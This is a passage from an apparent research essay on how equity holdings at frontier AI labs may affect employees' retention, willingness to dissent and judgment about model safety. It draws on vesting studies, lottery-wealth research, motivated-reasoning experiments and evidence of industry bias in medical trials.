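An employee who has decided to leave has a reason to stay until the next batch of equity vests. Angela Ahrendts, the chief executive of Burberry, announced in 2013 that she was leaving for Apple. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2015), an early draft of a study of executives, notes that she then stayed for almost a year, until an £8 million grant had vested.

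Employees who want to leave have less reason to wait for a sale date if the company lets former staff take part, as OpenAI did in its October 2025 tender offer and Anthropic did on its first day of trading. But someone planning to criticise the company has more to gain from waiting. Take an Anthropic employee who has $10 million of vested stock and may sell 35 per cent of it after the annual results. If she speaks a week before that date and the price falls 2 per cent, she gets $70,000 less for those shares than if she had sold them first. One engineer's opinion will rarely move the share price of a trillion-dollar company by 2 per cent, so she is more likely to wait because she wants cash before she gives up a salary or hires a lawyer.

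Departures can also prompt further departures. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) models firms whose prospects worsen when skilled people leave, giving the remaining staff a reason to leave too. In the model, vesting equity helps prevent such a run because the people who stay receive more when others leave. At a company as big as Anthropic, this effect would be weak. If employees holding a tenth of all staff equity awards resigned, and half of those awards were unvested, they would forfeit about 145 million of roughly 18 billion shares. Everyone else's stake would grow by 0.8 per cent.

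### Evidence that vesting holds people

Companies that fear losing people may choose longer vesting schedules, so simply comparing schedules and departures can mislead. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studies a case in which vesting changed for a reason unrelated to retention. An American accounting rule adopted in December 2004 made companies count unvested options as an expense. To avoid the charge, 723 firms let their executives' options vest immediately. On average, chief executives' options vested 19 months early, and chief executives who left could keep an extra $0.8 million, about a year's worth of their equity pay.

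The rule took effect at different times depending on when a company's financial year ended, a date fixed long before. Jochem and colleagues used this difference in timing to separate the effect of early vesting from other differences between firms. Departures rose first at the firms that had to comply in 2005 and a year later at those that had to comply in 2006. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options that vested early raised voluntary departures of chief executives from 5 to 21.2 per cent a year. Among a wider group of top executives, the rate rose from 8.8 to 21.3 per cent.

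The study is unusually useful here because early vesting mostly removed the penalty for leaving rather than making the executives newly rich, and many of them left. But as far as the study shows, they were not leaving in protest. The size of the effect applies only to firms whose decision to vest options early depended on the accounting deadline. Some executives may also have just brought forward a departure they had planned for the original vesting date.

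Ordinary employees seem to delay their departures rather than cancel them. In *The option to quit*, Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) studied companies that gave options to a broad group of staff, and used unexpected changes in the value of unvested options to test whether the options caused people to stay. Fewer people left in the years after a large grant, but in the third year departures rose by as much as they had fallen in total until then.

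Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, measured the delay with records on individual employees. They compared the number who quit just after a vesting date with the number expected if the date hadn't mattered. The quitting rate rose by 88 to 239 per cent, and the typical delay was three to five months. Only voluntary leavers clustered after vesting dates, and the effect grew with the value of their unexercised options.

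These results probably apply to AI researchers better than the executive study's do, because they cover ordinary staff. A researcher who loves her work may be less likely to want to leave, but if she does, she has the same reason to wait for her next batch of equity, which is likely to be much bigger than theirs. A few months' delay hardly matters if she is only changing jobs, but if she wants to warn people about a model that the lab will release in six weeks, a warning five months later is of little use.

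### The labs have shortened their cliffs

A one-year cliff makes the first year especially risky for a dissenter. A new hire with a $1 million grant who loses her job after 11 months gets no stock, while one who lasts another month gets $250,000 worth.

OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the cliff, and xAI made a similar change that summer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI wanted to let new employees take risks without fearing that they would lose their job before their first stock arrived, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). The company presumably had bold projects in mind, but the change protects a new hire who objects to a launch just as well. If she loses her job after five months, she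 now keeps about $104,000 of a $1 million grant that vests monthly over four years.

She still forfeits the other $896,000, so her main financial reason to stay remains. The labs also made the change to win scarce recruits from one another. Walker, an analyst at Carta, thought the change unlikely to spread to startups in general (*OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, 2025). No other frontier lab seems to have announced a similar change in 2026.

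### Departures after the labs' share sales

Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day Anthropic listed. Two weeks later, there was still no public count of departures, and staff had been free to sell only a tenth of their holdings. A better test of whether staff leave once they can sell will come after the annual results in early 2027, when they can sell much more. OpenAI's repeated tender offers would allow a similar test, but the company has not published its departures by date.

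A tender offer covers only vested stock, so an employee who sells would still forfeit any unvested equity by leaving. The view in Wilson's article that sales help companies keep people may therefore be consistent with the evidence that people leave once their options vest.

Even a clear jump in resignations after a sale would not by itself show that money had freed critics. Some of those leaving would be retiring, starting companies, or moving to a rival that had replaced their unvested stock. A study would have to compare the number who left with the usual rate and find out what they did next.

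### The case that wealth brings independence

Under the logarithmic utility of the previous section, each further million matters less to someone who already has many. The researcher who would forfeit $7.5 million by leaving after a year loses 1.15 units of utility if she has $1 million in other savings, but 0.29 units, a quarter as much, if she has $20 million.

Savings can also replace a salary. A common rule of thumb for retirees is to spend 4 per cent of their savings each year. An Anthropic employee with $10 million of vested stock at the offer price could sell $1 million on the first day, enough to spend $40,000 a year before tax under that rule. That is not much to live on in San Francisco. Selling another $3.5 million after the results would raise this to $180,000 a year, enough to live on comfortably even if no one would hire her again.

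*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, tracks about 200,000 Swedish lottery players of working age through official records to study what people do when they suddenly become richer. It compares players who had the same chances in a given draw, so that only luck determined who won more. The prizes totaled about $650 million, and almost 1,500 of them exceeded 1 million kronor (about $140,000).

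Winners carried on working much as before. Their yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize, and the drop lasted more than ten years. For a prize of 1 million kronor, that was a drop of 5.5 per cent of average earnings, or 1.3 fewer hours of work a week. The share of people in work fell by 2 percentage points. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer, occupation or industry, and they earned less from self-employment. So money they could spend freely led few of them to leave their jobs, even though 1 million kronor was nearly six years of median disposable income.

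The lottery is weaker evidence about fortunes as large as those at Anthropic. The largest lump-sum prize in the scratch-card game was 5 million kronor, about $700,000. If the 1.1 per cent figure held for fortunes of any size, someone with $44 million would cut her earnings by $484,000 a year, which is more than many lab employees' salaries.

Inheritances appear to have a stronger effect. Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen's *The Carnegie conjecture* used tax records to compare people's work before and after an inheritance. Single people who received about $150,000 were roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as those who received less than $25,000. IZA World of Labor's *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply* reports that 18.2 per cent of single workers who inherited at least $150,000 in 1982 dollars (about $500,000 today) left the labour force. That implies a share of between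 4 and 5 per cent for inheritances under $25,000.

The gap of about 14 percentage points is nearly three times what the Swedish result would predict for half a million dollars. This may be partly because many in the top group inherited far more than the minimum. Heirs also differ in ways that lottery winners in the same draw do not. Some had expected the money for years and planned around it, and those from richer families may have had other wealth to live on. The lottery result is therefore better evidence of the effect of money itself.

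Neither study covers people who enjoy their work, or think it matters, as much as AI researchers tend to. Enjoyment should make researchers even less inclined to stop working than the Swedish lottery winners were. A strong moral objection could have the opposite effect, since a researcher who already wants to leave needs only the money to do so, and most lottery winners had no such reason to quit. The studies also didn't measure whether richer people argued more with their employers. The evidence suggests that wealth by itself doesn't make many people leave, but it shows little about how often wealth frees someone who already wants to object.

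### Why rich employees may stay anyway

People get used to spending, and a large mortgage taken out in the expectation that more stock will vest can make an employee with $5 million more dependent on her job than she was with $500,000. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports, citing The New York Times, that many Anthropic employees plan to buy and furnish family homes and support relatives, and that some are looking into donations worth millions.

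Donors may also be an exception to the rule that each additional million matters less, because the tenth million given to a malaria charity can protect about as many children as the first. An employee who plans to give away most of her fortune therefore has a reason to keep earning however rich she becomes. She may find that reason harder to distrust because it is unselfish.

The job also gives her things she can't buy elsewhere. A researcher at a frontier lab works with unreleased models and enormous amounts of computing power, among colleagues whose respect she values. If she thinks the work is dangerous, she may also believe she can do more about it from inside. She would still have these reasons to stay if all her stock vested tomorrow.

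She also depends on the share price until she sells. Pau reports in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, leaving employees who had kept their shares worse off. An Anthropic employee who sells as much as she can of a $10 million stake will still hold $5.5 million of it after the annual results. The regulation in the previous section that cut the lab's value by 20 per cent would then cost her $1.1 million instead of $2 million. If she has $1 million of other savings, and ignoring tax, her loss of well-being would be about half what it would have been before she sold anything.

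## Experiments on how a financial stake changes judgment

Employees who own a lot of Anthropic stock may well consider its models safer than outsiders do, but not necessarily because of the stock. People who already think the models are safe are more willing to work there. That would be a selection effect, a difference between groups caused by who joins or leaves them. In an incentive effect, the financial stake itself changes people's beliefs or conduct. A survey of staff can't easily separate the two, even with excellent data on how much stock each person owns.

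The same problem arises with lawyers, who tend to predict that their own side will win. Spamann (2024), reviewing the research, repeats the objection that lawyers choose which side to work for. Randomly assigning the stake removes this objection, much as the draw did in the study of Swedish lottery players. People who get the stake and people who don't start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so any later difference in their opinions comes from the stake or from chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the sample is large enough.

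Experiments can also show whether people believe what they say. An engineer might privately worry about a model but tell a journalist it is safe, because alarming news would lower the value of her shares. Or she might have convinced herself that it is safe. If she is hiding her worry, she may admit it in an anonymous survey or after she has sold her shares. If she believes what she says, she will make the same error everywhere, including in her own decisions about testing. Experimenters usually distinguish the two by asking for answers in private and paying for accuracy, which gives anyone who was pretending a reason to stop.

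### Bargainers who knew their side first

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of students negotiate a settlement to a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a crash. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) reports that every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the students, and that a student who guessed a real judge's award to within $5,000 earned another dollar. Pairs had half an hour to settle, and each side paid legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

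Some students learned which side they were on before reading the testimony. Others learned it just before bargaining, after they had read the testimony and made their estimates. Among pairs who knew their sides first, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Both groups had the same money at stake when they bargained, so the difference came from how they had read the evidence. People seem to find it easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to shift an honest estimate afterwards.

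The true effect is probably smaller than the original experiment found. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their sides first again settled less often, but the difference was substantially smaller. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were more consistent with no effect than with an effect like the original one. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success, because the effect went in the same direction and the students' one-sided weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the lower settlement rate.

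*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a way to reduce this bias in a later version of the experiment. The researchers told 98 business students their sides at the start and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining. Of the pairs who made lists, 4 per cent failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. The average gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge fell from $21,783 to $4,676. In earlier work, telling students about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

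So an AI researcher who knows that her shares could bias her judgment may be no better protected than one who has never thought about it. Writing down the ways her safety case could be wrong might help her more.

### Auditors and agents paid for accuracy

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time and the second group 21 per cent. An imaginary client was enough to produce this difference, since no money depended on the answers and nobody had to defend them. When the auditors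 worked out the right figures themselves, the two groups did not differ significantly.

The second experiment added money and a test of private belief. In groups of four, 112 people negotiated the sale of an invented company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. After advising their clients, the agents gave an appraisal that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's appraisal of $14 million.

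The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both groups knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for only an eighth of the gap between the two valuations.

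Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents earned their money. Some had a fixed fee of $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some might get a reward from the client afterwards. The type of pay had no significant effect on the private appraisals. In a third experiment every agent had a fixed fee, and the sellers' agents still gave higher appraisals than the buyers' agents, $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million.

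This result is a problem for the theory that equity is what biases AI researchers. If taking a side is enough to bias judgment, an engineer paid entirely in cash would also lean towards her lab's view of its own models. But the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of pay. It divided 56 agents between two sides and three pay schemes, leaving only about nine in each combination, and the sums were a few dollars.

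### Advisers who knew their commission first

Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen isolated the effect of money more cleanly in *Bribing the Self*. Participants recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission if they recommended a particular one. Some learned about the commission before comparing the investments, and others only after forming an opinion. Those who learned about it before comparing gave more biased advice, although the commission was the same.

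An adviser who knows about the commission from the start can let it sway her comparison of the investments and then give what feels like honest advice. If she has already decided that the investment without the commission is better, she can earn the commission only by knowingly misleading the client. RIA Intel's *Advisor ethics can resemble a house of mirrors* reports that the experiments had more than 2,000 participants in total and that the researchers found limits to how far advisers could deceive themselves.

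Staff at frontier labs are nearly always in the position of the advisers who knew their incentive before they saw the evidence. An engineer learns the size of her equity grant when she gets her offer, before she reads the evidence on each new model. Unlike an employee, an outside evaluator could in principle judge a model before knowing who would pay for the work.

### Debaters who persuaded themselves

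People also come to believe what they have to argue. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) tested this at international debating competitions, where experienced debaters who badly wanted to win were randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion. Their beliefs about relevant facts shifted towards their assigned side, and they became more confident that their side was right. In an earlier version of the study (2019), they also became more willing to donate to charities that fitted their side.

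The shifts were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after the teams had exchanged arguments for an hour and when the researchers multiplied the reward for accurate answers by ten. If debaters had only been feigning their views, the larger reward should have led more of them to state their real opinion.

The debaters were competing to win, not for money. Two of the researchers describe an earlier laboratory experiment that did involve money in *Persuasion and self persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020). Participants took an intellectual test and then bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well became more confident that they had, even when overconfidence could lose them their bets. Confidence also made people more persuasive. A lab employee who has to convince investors, recruits or legislators that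 her company is careful would therefore be more persuasive if she believed it, whether or not she owned any shares.

### Israeli voters with $100 of stock

Most of these experiments concerned invented companies or cases the participants had never heard of. *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) tested whether owning financial assets could change votes in a real election, on an issue that had divided the country for decades.

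In February 2015, about six weeks before Israel's general election, researchers randomly assigned 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to receive assets worth about $50 or $100. The other 309 received nothing. The average Israeli earned a little under $80 a day. Most of the assets tracked a stock index, a bank or a telecoms company, either Israeli or Palestinian. About 200 people instead received a voucher they could use to buy into an index. Each week the holders could trade up to a tenth of their portfolio, and anyone who failed to enter a decision lost that tenth, which gave them a good reason to follow prices.

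Jha and Shayo tried to keep participants from connecting the shares with politics. They asked about political views in separate surveys, and their surveys were among 110 that the panel received over two months. When they asked the investors what researchers might learn from the study, only one mentioned the election.

Left and right in Israel divide mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians, and the left favours restarting peace talks. Among those offered assets, 30.9 per cent voted for the left and 31.2 per cent for the right, compared with 24.8 and 35.8 per cent in the control group. Adjusting for past votes and personal characteristics barely changed the estimates, though the fall in the right's share was only of borderline statistical significance. The figures for those offered assets include the fifth who never took them up. Among those who did, the left gained an estimated 7.3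 percentage points and the right lost 5.4.

Although shares tend to rise when peace looks likelier, voters are unlikely to have been protecting their portfolios, because one vote had almost no effect on share prices. Jha and Shayo found that when the polls implied one more point for the right, the Israeli shares in the study fell by about 1.6 per cent, or $1.60 on a $100 holding. About 4.2 million Israelis voted, so one person's vote would have changed the value of that holding by less than a hundredth of a cent.

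The experiment also tested this explanation directly. A third of the investors had to cash out the weekend before the election, which left them with no stake in the result. On a right-to-left scale, these investors' votes moved about twice as far as those of investors who still held their assets. The votes of people with $100 moved hardly more than those of people with $50.

The investors' opinion of the policy had changed. They became more willing to accept specific concessions, such as dividing Jerusalem, and more likely to think that a peace agreement would help Israel's economy, but they did not expect to gain more from it personally. The new view of the economy and a greater emphasis on economic issues together account for about 30 per cent of the rise in support for peace initiatives. The effect was also larger among cautious people, perhaps because following the market had made the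 conflict look riskier to them. In a survey of 943 participants a year later, those who had been offered assets were still 4.9 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the left if an election were held that day.

This is strong evidence that even a small stake can change sincere political opinions, but it doesn't show that the new opinions were biased. Conflict is bad for the economy, and people who started reading the financial news may have learned that. An AI engineer who grows more optimistic after receiving stock could likewise have learned something true about her company. We could only tell whether her optimism was mistaken by comparing it with the facts, and for the largest AI risks those facts don't yet exist.

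### The follow-up in England

In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo ran a similar experiment with a national sample in England. They gave participants substantial sums to invest over six weeks. According to an early draft (Margalit and Shayo, 2017), 62 per cent of participants had never invested in the stock market before.

Those who invested in stocks moved to the right on economic questions. They attributed success more to merit and less to luck, and they became more supportive of privatising national insurance, which pays for British state pensions. The Israelis had moved to the left on peace, but on economic policy they moved slightly to the right, if at all. They also became more inclined to think that poor people should take care of themselves.

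The two experiments suggest that owning shares makes people somewhat friendlier to markets. A lab employee who owns shares might therefore become more sceptical of regulation in general, beyond any worry about her own company's profits. This is an extrapolation, because neither experiment measured people's views on rules for a company whose shares they owned.

Financial incentives do not all move moral views in the same direction. Chen and Reinhart (2025), in *Markets and morality*, randomly assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions. In low-income countries, workers who had to compete for their pay became more attached to moral rules that hold regardless of the consequences, which is the opposite of what we would expect if money simply weakened principles.

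### From $100 in the market to $10 million in one lab

The stakes in the Israeli experiment were small and fairly broad. If Jha and Shayo divided the assets evenly, about half the investors held an index fund and the rest held shares in a single bank or telecoms company, whose performance largely follows the economy. They chose companies with no obvious connection to the peace process. They also expected large stakes in companies that profit from conflict would have weakened the effect on support for peace initiatives.

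The same difference matters for AI. A rule that cut Anthropic's value by 20 per cent, as in the earlier example, would cost someone with $10 million of its stock $2 million, giving that person a reason to worry about the rule. If Anthropic makes up 2 per cent of an index fund, someone with $10 million in the fund would lose only $40,000, and might gain it back if the rule helped the fund's other companies or prevented a disaster that would have hurt them all. By following the market, the fund's investor might learn to worry about AI accidents, much as Israelis learned to worry about the cost of conflict.

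A larger stake need not have a proportionally larger effect. If a small holding works by making people pay attention, $50 may be enough, which would explain why doubling the sum did so little. Lab employees already pay close attention to their company, so a stake may do little to increase it. In the Israeli experiment, the effect on attitudes to peace was larger among people who had not recently traded shares.

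But a $10 million stake could also affect judgment through self-interest, which a $100 stake is too small to test. Jha and Shayo noted that larger stakes might give people a direct incentive to change how they act politically. Their experiment therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the effect of an employee's fortune.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that people discount advice too little when the adviser discloses a conflict of interest, and that disclosure can make the adviser more biased. Anyone who hears an Anthropic researcher discuss AI risk can easily find out that she probably owns millions of dollars of the company's stock, but may still not discount what she says enough.

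Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had inspected the jar closely suggested a figure. When advisers earned more if the participants' guesses were accurate, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more if the guesses were high, they suggested about $20 if participants did not know about this incentive and about $24 if they did. Participants who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so the average guess rose from about $17 without disclosure to $18 with it.

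Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount their advice and want to offset that. They may also feel that listeners who have been warned have only themselves to blame. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found more evidence for both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more obliged to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. They felt less obliged when they could decide in private or heard about the conflict from someone other than the adviser.

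Later work has qualified the result. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (2013), Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosure had no significant effect. Sah and Loewenstein showed in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that disclosure could improve advice when advisers were free to turn down the conflicting payment, because many refused it to avoid having to disclose it. An employee paid largely in stock rarely has that choice, at least until she can sell.

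Disclosure is therefore still useful, particularly for readers who can check a claim against other evidence. But a researcher who mentions her shares at the start of a talk hasn't corrected any bias in her judgment, and her audience can't know how much to discount her claims.

### What no laboratory can reproduce

A typical Anthropic employee's stake is about 100,000 times the largest stake in the Israeli experiment. The reward for honesty in these studies was also tiny. Debaters kept their slanted beliefs even when they were paid ten times as much for accuracy, but that may still have been too little to make anyone think hard.

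Most participants also held their stake for only an hour or two, and the investors for only a few weeks. Lab employees hold equity for years, among colleagues who own the same stock. Their bias could grow as each doubtful judgment becomes the starting point for the next, or it could fade as they get used to being rich. The follow-up in Israel suggests that an early change of mind can last, but those participants no longer held the assets they had been given.

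No experiment put the participants' own lives at stake. An AI researcher who wrongly decides that a model is safe could, in the worst case, die of the mistake. That gives her a reason to be careful, but a weak one, because her private opinion barely changes the chance of a disaster, as the earlier calculation of one employee's influence showed. Believing that the model is safe also lets her expect both to get rich and to survive. The danger could therefore strengthen motivated reasoning instead of correcting it. It could also frighten some people enough to outweigh any amount of money, and these experiments can't show which reaction is more common.

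The participants in these experiments were students, auditors, debaters and voters, not AI workers. A lab could run a closer test by randomly choosing some new hires to receive cash in place of some of their stock. It could then ask both groups to predict anonymously how often the next model will fail particular safety tests, and reward accurate predictions. If the group with more stock underestimated the failure rate and the other group did not, the extra stock would be the likely cause.

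## Studies of financial interests in medicine and science

Drug companies have paid doctors and medical researchers for decades, through grants, consulting fees, meals and shares. The sums are often far larger than those in the experiments, and the judgments involved affect other people's health. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry's influence on medical research since the mid-1990s. Almost none of these studies could assign the money at random, so selection is again a problem, since a company may pay an expert because she already likes its drug.

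### What company-funded trials report

Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, published the largest summary, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017). It pools 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the manufacturer's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones would.

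Sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as other studies to reach conclusions that favoured the product, a slightly larger difference than for their results. Their conclusions also matched their results about 17 per cent less often, though only six papers had looked at this.

Careless methods don't seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as others on standard checks for bias, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment).

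### Opinions on heart drugs and passive smoking

In the mid-1990s, doctors argued about whether calcium-channel blockers, a class of heart drugs, were safe. In *Conflict-of-interest in the debate over calcium-channel antagonists*, Stelfox (1998) classified articles from the dispute (70, according to Times Higher Education) by the position they took and asked the writers about their dealings with drug companies.

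| Position on the drugs | Ties to a maker of them | Ties to any drug company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supportive | 96% | 100% |
| Neutral | 60% | 67% |
| Critical | 37% | 43% |

The pattern in the middle column could mean that money bought opinions, but the last column makes that harder to believe. Companies selling rival heart drugs stood to gain from the scare, so if money were the whole explanation, they should have had paid critics of their own. But only about 6 per cent of the critics had ties solely to companies that didn't make calcium-channel blockers. Perhaps writers who get on well with the industry take a kinder view of drugs in general, or perhaps companies look for people who do.

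Tobacco research shows a much stronger association. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, collected 106 reviews of the evidence on second-hand smoke. Writers with tobacco industry affiliations produced 29 of the 39 reviews that concluded it was harmless. The odds of finding no harm were 88 times as high for affiliated writers as for others. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75 per cent chance is odds of three to one. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 16 to 477, but the association is very large even at the low end.

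Neither the quality of the reviews nor their publication year explained the gap. Selection could explain much of it, though. Writers counted as affiliated if they were known to have taken the industry's money or joined activities it sponsored, and a tobacco company that wanted a sceptical review could invite a known sceptic to write one.

### Meals and prescriptions

Even small gifts to doctors are associated with what they prescribe. In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues matched American payment records from 2013 with the prescriptions of 279,669 doctors. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting a drug prescribed it more than others did, with odds ratios from 1.18 for a cholesterol drug to 2.18 for an antidepressant.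 The antidepressant made up 0.6 per cent of prescriptions in its class, so an odds ratio of 2.18 would raise its share to about 1.3 per cent.

The payment records covered August to December, but the prescription records covered the whole year, so many of the prescriptions must have been written before the meal. Sales staff also have good reason to buy meals for doctors who already prescribe their drug. DeJong and colleagues describe their result only as an association.

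Following the same doctors through a rule change gives better evidence. In *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (2017), Larkin, Ang and colleagues studied doctors at 19 American teaching hospitals that restricted visits and gifts from drug sales staff. Before the restrictions, the promoted drugs had a market share of about 19 per cent among these doctors. Afterwards, that share fell by 1.67 percentage points compared with similar doctors elsewhere. Selection can't easily explain the fall, because the doctors were the same before and after. But the hospitals restricted sales visits and gifts together, so either change could have caused it.

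### Where the bias enters

A company can get favourable trial results in several ways that don't require anyone to misjudge anything, and each calls for a different remedy. It can test only its most promising drugs, compare them with weak competitors, or choose patients who are likely to respond. It can also leave disappointing results unpublished or describe mediocre ones generously.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, ruled out the first two explanations by comparing trials of the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

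Oostrom found that across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective, relative to the treatments it was tested against, when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. It was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective treatment in the trial. Oostrom counted a trial arm as sponsored if the manufacturer had paid for the work or a researcher had declared ties to the manufacturer, so the estimate combines the effects of company funding and researchers' personal financial interests. Excluding trials that qualified only through declared ties lowered the estimate slightly.

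Companies chose more effective drugs to test and worse drugs to compare them with. Simple comparisons of sponsored and independent trials, including most of those behind the Cochrane figures, therefore combine the effects of sensible investment and bias.

Trial design explained little of what remained. Dosage, length, patients' ages and severity of illness were mostly similar whoever paid for the trial, and together they predicted only 4 per cent of the sponsorship effect. That estimate is imprecise (the data are consistent with anything up to 45 per cent), and a company could have biased a trial in ways the records don't show.

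Selective publication explained much more of the effect. Results for sponsored drugs were more likely to be published when the drug did well, and this pattern was much weaker for unsponsored drugs. To see how many results could be missing, Oostrom looked up 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and had results for only 23 per cent. By a rough estimate, adding the missing trials would remove about 90 per cent of the effect if there were three for every one in the data and they resembled the unpublished trials that had come to light. Under a milder assumption, it would remove roughly half.

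From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, which made it harder to conceal trials with unwelcome results. The tendency of industry-funded trials to favor the sponsor's product then shrank. Other rules and research practices were changing at the same time, so the decline can't all be attributed to registration.

Most company-funded research still reports favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Successful trials attract more citations, which probably inflates both figures.

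*Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2002 survey of 3,247 American scientists in which 15.5 per cent admitted changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funding source. The true share may well be higher, since few people volunteer such an admission. Those who admitted it knew what they were doing, unlike the advisers and debaters who had persuaded themselves.

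### Investigators who own shares

In medicine, a shareholder in a drug company is in the position closest to that of an AI lab employee with equity, because she gains directly if the drug succeeds. Research grants go to institutions, consultants usually keep their fees whatever the trial finds, and doctors receive free meals before they write prescriptions. Such payments may create gratitude or hope of more.

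Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome*, examined 509 trials from three leading medical journals. They called a trial favourable if the treatment beat its comparison by a statistically significant margin. Half of the company-funded trials had at least one author who owned shares in the company.

Of the 81 trials with a shareholding author, 75 per cent were favourable, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. This comparison is unfair because the rest include every trial with purely non-profit funding. The published counts allow a fairer comparison within the company-funded trials, but it gives only ranges because the counts don't show the results of the seven shareholder trials with mixed funding.

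| Trials | Number | Favourable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-profit funding | 244 | 38% |
| Company funding, no shareholding author | 74 | 43–53% |
| Company funding, shareholding author | 74 | 73–82% |

Most of the extra success of company-funded trials came from trials with shareholders among the authors. After adjusting for funding and other financial ties, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado still found an odds ratio of 3.53 for shareholding (1.59 to 7.86). Fees, grants and even employment at the company no longer made a clear difference.

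This is suggestive, but the shares may be a marker for something else. Company employees hold shares, and they presumably appear as authors most often on the company's most important trials, which it starts only after promising earlier results. An outside investigator may buy shares because she has good reason to expect success. Authors also declared their own holdings, and some employees may have declared their job but not their stock. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado advise caution because the different ties overlap heavily. An earlier study of major cardiovascular trials found no link between authors' declared interests and results.

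It is also unclear whether shares are worse than other personal payments. Ahn and colleagues checked 195 drug trials for ties between the lead investigators and the drug's maker, including undisclosed ones. Of the trials whose leaders had a tie, 78 per cent were positive, compared with 52 per cent of the others. After adjusting for who funded the trial, the odds ratio was 3.57, almost the same as the figure for shares. Yet only 10 per cent of these investigators owned stock, and consulting payments were far more common.

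Both studies recorded whether someone had a financial interest but not how large it was, so they can't show whether a researcher with $10 million of stock is more biased than one with $10,000.

### Advisers with ties to one company or to several

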